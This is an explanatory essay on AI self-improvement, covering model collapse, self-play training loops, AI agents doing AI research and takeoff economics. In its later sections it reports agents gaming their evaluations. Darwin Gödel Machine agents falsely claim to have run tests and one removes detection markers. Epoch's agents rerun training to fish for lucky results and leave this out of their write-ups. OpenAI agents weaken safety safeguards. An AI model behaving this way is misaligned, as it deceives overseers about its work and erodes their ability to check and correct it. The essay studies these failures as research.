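Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models got worse at predicting real text. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out unusual wording from the start.

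### Keeping the original data

Developers can keep the human writing they already have when they train models on model output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur when each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Even without the original data, larger samples can prevent the variance from collapsing. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that a bell curve refitted only to its latest samples keeps some variance if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from generation to generation. With the plain formula, fitting to *M* samples multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*M*. If successive generations have 100, 200, 300 samples and so on, the expected variance shrinks towards zero, but about 87% remains after a million generations. If they have 100, 400, 900 and so on, it never falls below 98% of its original value.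 *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, the share of real data can also shrink towards zero without causing collapse.

A model can avoid collapse without improving. A bell curve that keeps its original variance, for example, contains nothing new. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) base an argument about closed loops on this point in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A model that learns to match its predecessor's output perfectly is the same model again. Random error or filtering could make it better or worse, but the goal of matching the predecessor gives no way to tell which. They conclude that self-improvement needs a standard beyond reproducing the model's current output.

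Their argument rules out much less than their subtitle suggests. According to the subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". They use the term to mean building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, and a neural network that does this counts. They also accept proof checkers, experiments and measured performance as sources of correction, and they point out that a system could have all of these without people. AlphaGo Zero meets their requirement because the rules of Go determine who won. They themselves describe the argument as narrower than an impossibility theorem.

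The correction can also become rarer over time. Suppose generation *s* gets a share α<sub>*s*</sub> of its data from outside. In Zenil's model, the fraction of the original error left after *t* generations is

(1 − α<sub>1</sub>)(1 − α<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>)

If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error is left after 99 generations, and the error keeps falling. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains. So a loop can become almost closed and still correct itself, as long as it doesn't close too quickly.

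*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies the other remedy, checking the model's output before training on it. In a simple statistical model, outside checking can make self-generated data useful without additional real data.

### Problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) builds a loop of this kind for language models. One model both proposes programming problems and solves them. In each problem, the model must predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Because the computer can run the programs, nobody has to supply the answers.

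The system accepts a proposed program only if it runs without errors, avoids some risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The model then tries the problem several times. If *r* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for proposing the problem is

- 0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1
- 1 − *r* otherwise.

A problem earns a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, 0.25 if it solves it in six, and 0 if it never solves it. This favours problems that are hard but possible, so the difficulty rises as the model improves. For solving, the model gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

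Zhao and colleagues used Absolute Zero to train Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths tests, although the training used only code. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with overall gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained more from a method that used human-written problems (4.5 points) than from Absolute Zero (3.2 points).

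The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. Zhao and colleagues supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the loop could have started without it. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The large improvement in maths suggests that practice partly brought out abilities the model already had.

### When the majority decides

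Running a program can't settle most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without any outside check. They made two copies of one model. The *Challenger* writes maths questions, the *Solver* answers each one 10 times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If *p* is the fraction of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for writing several similar questions in one batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. From 8,000 questions a round, the system keeps those where between three and seven answers match the most common one, and trains the Solver to give that answer.

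This worked at first. The maths score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 by about 6.5 points over three rounds, then fell in the fourth. Huang and colleagues also used a single model as both Challenger and Solver, which worked less well. They compared the majority answers with answers from Google's Gemini to find out how many were right.

| Round | Two models: majority answers correct | Two models: maths score | One model: majority answers correct | One model: maths score |
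|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

In a separate sample that used reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63% over the first three rounds. Gemini and GPT-4o also make mistakes, so the exact accuracy figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply in both comparisons.

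The majority answer became less reliable partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on the third round's. Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If six of the ten answers contain the same misconception, training makes the Solver more likely to repeat it, and perhaps eight answers will contain it next time.

Wrong answers only partly explain the drop. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71% of the majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also contributed.

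| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| External input | A model trained on human text, Python, one tiny program | A model trained on human text |
| Selection | Python's output, a verifier for programs that always give the same result | The majority answer, a judge that changes with the Solver |
| Population diversity | One model in two roles | Two copies of one model |
| Accumulation | The model's parameters and a store of past problems | The parameters of both models |

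Absolute Zero had the better check but scored lower on maths than R-Zero in the short run. Starting from the same model with 4 billion parameters, Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and R-Zero about 49. But R-Zero practised maths while Absolute Zero practised coding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

### Why the gains stall

Gains also stop early with methods other than R-Zero. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two maths models on answers the models had chosen themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds raised the scores little or lowered them.

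One possible cause is bad questions. Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) separated two parts of the loop that earlier work had mostly treated together: the filter that decides which problems enter training and the reward for solving them. Their model proposed Python programs and predicted what each would print. When they used the filter, it admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The reward depended either on the correct output or on how many of 16 attempts agreed. The model's accuracy before training was about 14%.

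| Reward for solving | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreeing with other attempts | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, the model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 training steps, it agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. This is reward hacking, since agreement was only a proxy for being right. The model rewarded for correct output failed because its training set filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, which left it nothing consistent to learn.

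Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but the reward still mattered in their second experiment, which used a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. Without the filter, models rewarded for correct output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. The filter also works by running the programs, so even the loop that rewarded agreement relied on Python. Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers only when something outside the model guaranteed that the questions had definite answers.

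When the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%, but when it let through 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. The problem was detectable earlier in the training data, where the model's agreement with itself had already begun to diverge from its accuracy when the filter let through only 5%.

A strict filter didn't keep the loop improving forever either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems entered the training set, mainly because few were at a useful level of difficulty. The model then practised on old problems until it could learn nothing more from them. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside, which would make the loop less closed.

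### New questions that aren't really new

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes R-Zero's decline to what it calls a *diversity illusion*. R-Zero penalizes questions that resemble others in the same batch, but it doesn't compare them with questions from earlier rounds, so the Challenger can return to old ones. It also compares only wording, so it misses questions that look different but need the same reasoning, such as one about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of repetition increased while R-Zero's own measure showed repetition falling.

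Their version stores all earlier questions. To compare two questions, it uses a coding model to write a short program that solves each one, then measures how similar the programs are. It also mixes some old questions into each round of training. With 4 billion parameters, the model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero had lost most of its gains by the fifth round. The remedy resembles training a rock-paper-scissors program against all past opponents, which stops it from cycling through the same strategies.

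R-Diverse still takes the majority answer as correct, so at least some of R-Zero's early decline came from repetition and not from bad answers. But R-Diverse is less closed than R-Zero, because its coding model and the model that compares the programs both come from outside the loop. Not all systems stall after three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that the score of a model for images and text rose from 50.7 to 54.1 in three rounds without external data and reached 56.6 after five.

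Human examples also widen the range of questions a model writes. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each model produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. The best method of using human examples produced about 29, more than the 20 in the examples themselves.

### How well can a model judge its own answers?

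*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses by judging itself. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ben must be a knave, because otherwise Ann would be a knight who had said something false. Ann's statement is therefore true, so she is a knight.

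Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters was given puzzles without answers and had to produce every solution, judgement and correction itself. It solved 31.0% of the puzzles at the start. One round of self-training raised this to 40.7%, and the best of the more elaborate methods reached 44.8%, while training that used the correct answers reached 53.3%. On the hardest puzzles, which involved six to eight people, three rounds of self-training raised the score from 10% to 20%. Replacing the last round with one that used correct answers raised it to 30% instead.

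The model's ability made a large difference. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. One with 12 billion, which criticized and revised its own answers, reached 52.8%, almost the 53.6% it achieved with correct answers. This supports Quintin Pope's suggestion that a learner can teach itself when it recognizes good answers better than it produces them. But these puzzles are especially favourable because their answers are easy to check. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 combinations, but checking one combination only requires going through their statements one at a time. Answers to many research questions can't be checked this easily.

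Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, go further and claim improvement on open-ended tasks, such as following instructions, with no verifier or separate judge. One model, the *Proposer*, writes a question and a hint. The other, the *Generator*, answers the question first without the hint and then with it. The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its first answer:

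δ = the average, over the words of the first answer, of [log *P*(word | question) − log *P*(word | question and hint)]

Here *P* is the probability the Generator assigns to each word given the earlier words. If it assigns every word a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.25 with it, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The Proposer learns to write questions and hints that produce a large δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The Generator then learns to prefer its answer with the hint over its answer without it. It trains on the half of the answer pairs with the smaller δ, because very large changes can make training unstable.

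G-Zero gained up to several points on standard tests, including 3.74 on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, and 5.21 on the 2025 AIME, a maths contest with 30 problems. The AIME gain equals between one and two problems.

A large δ shows that a hint changed the answer, but not that the answer improved. A convincing but false hint could also have a large δ. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method approaches the best possible Generator, but only if the questions cover enough ground and the answers with hints are usually better. A verifier or a good judge would normally establish the second condition, but the proof assumes it. The test scores suggest that this condition held well enough over a few rounds, but they can't show whether it would continue to hold.

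A separate language model can also be an unreliable judge. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Nine models picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With explicit criteria, the range rose to between 64% and 84%.

### A ranking of feedback signals

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and ranked the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers rank first, and a model's unaided self-assessment ranks last. They observe that the gains researchers have demonstrated follow this ranking, and that typical failures, including model collapse and loss of variety, occur when a loop relies on a signal too weak for it.

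In one study in the survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for accuracy. The models could make the text sound more like what they preferred without finding its errors.

The ranking fits most of the experiments above, but the reviewers noticed this pattern without measuring the relationship. Researchers can measure gains most easily in fields with verifiers, and Yu and colleagues found that most work on self-play is in those fields, so some of the pattern could come from where people have looked. The survey is also a sample, three quarters of it posted in 2026, and it covers only what AI companies choose to publish about their most advanced systems.

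Chen and colleagues add that the ranking doesn't help choose which questions are worth answering. Neither Python nor Lean can do this.

### Do models lock in their mistakes?

When Byrnes imagined a country of geniuses sealed in a data centre, he left out models that keep retraining on what they find. He has since predicted that if a model thinks about a question for a long time and developers train it only on its conclusion, this might work a little, but the model would get worse in the long run. Some conclusions would be wrong, training would fix them in place, and the model would reason from these confident false beliefs to further mistakes.

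The loops without an outside check support him in part. In an extreme case, Pu's unfiltered model became completely consistent and almost completely wrong. R-Zero's majority answers got less accurate every round, and its maths score eventually fell, though after four rounds it was still about four points above where it started. R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds with the same kind of majority vote, so mistakes don't always take over that quickly. But five rounds are too few to test a prediction about the long run.

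Loops with a reliable check largely avoid the problem, because the check rejects most mistakes before the model trains on them. The clearest example is AlphaProof, which learned from proofs that Lean had verified. Byrnes's prediction is therefore most plausible for subjects in which the only check on the model's output is the model itself.

Human mathematicians had no proof checker either, but contradictions between results exposed many of their mistakes. R-Zero never checks its answer to one question against its answers to others. A model that searched its own conclusions for contradictions, and withdrew those that failed this check, would be a fairer test of whether a model can use its own judgement to train that judgement. The models in these experiments were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Qi's results suggest that more capable models judge their own work much better.

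## AI agents doing AI research

Some AI research can be checked about as reliably as Python checked Absolute Zero's work, but much of it can't. A computer can test within minutes whether a new way of multiplying matrices on a chip gives the right answers faster than the old way. It takes far longer to find out whether a new training method will still help when the model is a thousand times larger, or whether a question was worth a month's work. AI *agents*, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, now do both sorts of research, but they have done much better where their results can be scored.

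### Evolving programs against a score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
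2. It shows these programs and their scores to a Gemini model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new version, with easy tests first so that it can drop bad versions cheaply.
4. The system stores the new version and its score in the database.

The database keeps several partly separate populations, so the search is less likely to end up with endless variations on one program.

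One of the problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rate each machine for a new job, and the evaluator tested the candidates in a simulator. The winner was

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.25 and scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.125 and scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which still has processors and memory in balance afterwards. Google put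 the formula to use and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that generates its proposed changes. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did this sort of tuning in days, when it had previously taken engineers months.

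This is a real case of an AI system helping to build its own successor, but the gain was small. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said that one round of this larger loop takes months. Later rounds could bring larger gains, or smaller ones if AlphaEvolve has already found the easy improvements.

### An agent that edits its own code

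AlphaEvolve used a fixed search procedure written by people. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for practical programs, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming problems instead.

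The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it a record of its attempt at a problem. The agent suggests an improvement to its own code and makes the change in a copy. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

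The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + *n*) × 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>)

where *α* is its score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of working descendants it has already produced directly. An agent that scores 50% and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. One that scores 30% and has none gets about 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the system from spending all its effort on the current leader.

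After 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software.

| Version | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Full system | 50% |
| No archive, always editing the latest agent | 23% |
| Archive kept, but the starting agent makes every change | 39% |

Without the archive, almost all of the improvement disappeared. A bad change could then spoil every later version, whereas the archive let the search go back to an older agent. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The gap between 39% and 50% suggests that agents also got better at improving agents, but the test used only 200 problems, so chance alone could easily move a score by three or four points.

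The changes were fairly ordinary. For example, agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to try several solutions and choose the best one. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the system became better at using it but could not make it smarter. People chose the problems and wrote the archive's rules, which the agents couldn't change.

Zhang and colleagues also saw reward hacking. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, so the researchers scored them on avoiding such false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both worked because of their scores, but an agent that can edit its own code may also be able to interfere with whatever produces its score.

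### Inventing a training method

Agents have done less well when they had to come up with the idea themselves. In *InnovationEval*, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method devised by people and published too recently to be in the training data of the two main models tested. In SDPO, a model that has received feedback on a failed attempt acts as a teacher for the same model without the feedback.

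Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Owen's longer report puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

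Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Suppose a new method performs the same as the old one on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they aren't sure how far the agents intended to cheat.

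The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had apparently memorized details of SDPO during training. It got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, but did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper to read.

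Epoch compared the agents with only one human-invented method, SDPO, chosen because it had worked. Many human researchers given the same computing budget would also fail to invent something as good, and Epoch did not test how many. The results therefore show that these agents fell well short of one successful human result, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. However, two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard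 on a different answer. The accompanying post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that such tests are still necessary because most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks that are easy to check.

### Agents at work in the labs

AI companies have much more data on agents than outside researchers do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that researchers may also have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of better task choices.

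Success rates depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% figure is a little surprising, because speed is easy to measure in such code and AlphaEvolve did well at similar work. But AlphaEvolve could make many scored attempts at one small piece of a program, while an agent with a delegated task has to produce something that fits into a large existing system.

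People still supplied most of the direction. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its staff set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents wrote. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This may be changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

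METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, measures them by *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. In METR's original method, a model with horizon *h* has an estimated chance of

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, where *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than about 7 hours.

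*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization but did worse when the task called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

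Horizons on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how well models do ordinary work in a lab. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in METR's human completion times probably can't explain such a large gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error in those times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A more likely explanation is that METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none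 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even so, agents may already be speeding up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. But it had no controlled comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

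### What a score can measure

The two systems that evolved programs and the research at OpenAI give quite different answers to the four questions about closed loops.

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Research at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Gemini, a starting program, the evaluator, chips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a starting agent, programming problems, chips | People's priorities and many of their ideas, published research, chips |
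| Selection | The evaluator's score | Software tests | Automatic scores for some parts, human judgement for the rest |
| Population diversity | Many programs, written by Gemini models | Many agents, all using one model | Many researchers, but many copies of a few models |
| Accumulation | A database of programs, and changes to Google's systems | An archive of agents | Code, records, people's memories, and each new model |

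Speed and loss are the easiest parts of AI research to score. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training, so anyone with the text can compute it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* uses the contest as a record of progress on one problem. Muon, a training algorithm developed in October 2024, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Contestants credit AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. The same essay describes an AI method that made a program for a step in protein-structure prediction over 15% faster than the best human version. An expert said that its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

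These scores are much better than a model's opinion of its own work, but they aren't verifiers the way Lean is. A program can pass every test and still give wrong answers on other inputs. A method that lowers loss on a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one, which can be extremely expensive. Loss is also only a proxy for what developers want, because a model that predicts text slightly better isn't necessarily better at research.

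The value of a research idea is much harder to score. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that experts rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers were each assigned an idea from either a person or an AI and spent over 100 hours carrying it out. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, their ratings of the AI ideas fell considerably more than their ratings of the human ones. The models were older and weaker than today's, but the experiment still shows that experts can misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it.

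Agents that produce more ideas make this worse. Suppose 5 of every 100 ideas are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The judge approves about 4.5 good ideas and 19 bad ones, so only about one approved idea in five is good. Doubling the number of ideas doubles both figures and leaves the proportion the same. A lab needs a better judge or better ideas to raise that proportion.

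AI research therefore covers most of the range of feedback signals that Chen, Wang and Qu ranked, from tests that a computer can run to a model's self-assessment. An automated lab could do very well on the parts that have a good metric and get stuck on the rest. How much that would slow it down depends on how much progress comes from many small gains in speed and loss, and how much from a few new ideas that are hard to recognize early. Muon is a bit of both, since it took original research but researchers could confirm that it worked by timing training runs.

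### Many agents with similar ideas

OpenAI can run thousands of agents at once, but they may not try thousands of different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended questions from real users. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Different companies' models gave similar answers, so a lab would not necessarily get much variety by mixing them. Research ideas can be repetitive too. In the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, only about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas were distinct.

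A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the quality of each agent's result is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own, and both follow bell curves. Running more agents gives more chances of a lucky individual part but doesn't change the shared part. If the shared part accounts for 80% of the variance, the best of a million agents is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is about as good as the best of 40 fully independent researchers. Nobody has measured the real share for AI research, and similar metaphors don't prove that agents would run similar experiments. Agents that start with the same idea could also diverge after reading the results of their experiments.

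Contact between agents could further reduce variety and might spread bad habits, such as the fishing for lucky runs in Epoch's test. If one agent's inflated result went undetected, others might copy its method, and a lab could end up with many agents that agree because they all cheated in the same way.

Keeping teams apart for a while, as in the partly connected groups that invented remedies, would help contain this and preserve variety, but useful tricks would also spread more slowly.

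### Do lessons last from one project to the next?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both store everything that worked, but only within a narrow task. AlphaEvolve needs a new evaluator and starting program for each new problem, and a good formula for assigning jobs to machines doesn't help with matrix multiplication. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over better. Its best agents still outperformed the starting agent when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models, because better editing tools are useful whichever model uses them.

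Human researchers also learn lessons about method, such as which kinds of experiment tend to mislead. Chen and colleagues describe evidence of what they call "scientific amnesia" in automated research, where agents' behaviour improves from one campaign to the next but no knowledge of method builds up. They also distinguish improvements by how long they last. A corrected answer disappears when the task ends, while changes to an agent's tools, instructions or stored notes can last indefinitely. So an agent can keep improvements even if its model never changes, but someone has to decide which notes are correct. A false lesson could mislead every later project, as a false theorem can mislead later papers that rely on it.

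A model can also learn earlier results through training. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol on Epoch's test because SDPO had entered its training data in the meantime. People produced that result, but a lab could also train models on its agents' own discoveries. This is slow because each round requires a new model, and it again raises Byrnes's worry about training on conclusions that might be wrong. AI companies have an advantage here because the most useful results go straight into working code, where mistakes are more likely to show up than in notes.

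People still provide much of the continuity between research projects. Researchers at OpenAI remember what failed last year and choose what to try next, even when agents write most of the code. An automated lab would need a replacement for that memory, and none of the studies here tested such a replacement over several projects.

### The case for keeping people involved

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that labs should train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to interpreting results, rather than try to replace their researchers. They call this *co-improvement* and think it would be faster than full automation because people and AI are good at different things. They point out that past leaps in AI combined a new method with new data, as when the AlexNet network was trained on the ImageNet collection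 of labelled pictures, and that people found these combinations only after many dead ends. They also think co-improvement would be safer because people could steer at every step, whereas a fully automatic system might pursue a badly specified goal.

Their position paper has no experiments comparing the two approaches. The evidence from 2026 supports their claim about speed, since agents still need a lot of steering on longer tasks and have weak research judgement. That may change. In OpenAI's interviews, one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. If AI systems become better at judging research as well as doing it, waiting for people will slow them down.

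The safety argument for human oversight holds even if people don't have better ideas than the AI. OpenAI reported in October that two of its agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar on a small scale when it removed its detector's markers. A person outside the loop can notice when a score no longer measures what it used to, which a system that learns only from that score has no incentive to do.

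But a person can do this only by looking closely at the work, and agents produce a lot of it. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Epoch's staff had to go through the agents' transcripts to discover that good-looking results came from lucky reruns, and no researcher can read nearly six days of work that carefully every day. Labs will probably rely on other AI systems for much of the reading, and those systems may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

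## From research returns to takeoff speed

AI agents may already be speeding up AI research, but the speedup won't necessarily grow. If AI made research three times as fast and the factor stayed at three, a lab would do three years' work every year. Takeoff would be far quicker if each improvement also made the next one arrive sooner. To decide which of these to expect, economists use a standard equation that they first applied to the growth of whole economies.

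### Building the equation

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, including algorithms and training methods. If *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The simplest assumption is that twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. Kremer made the same assumption about population and technology.

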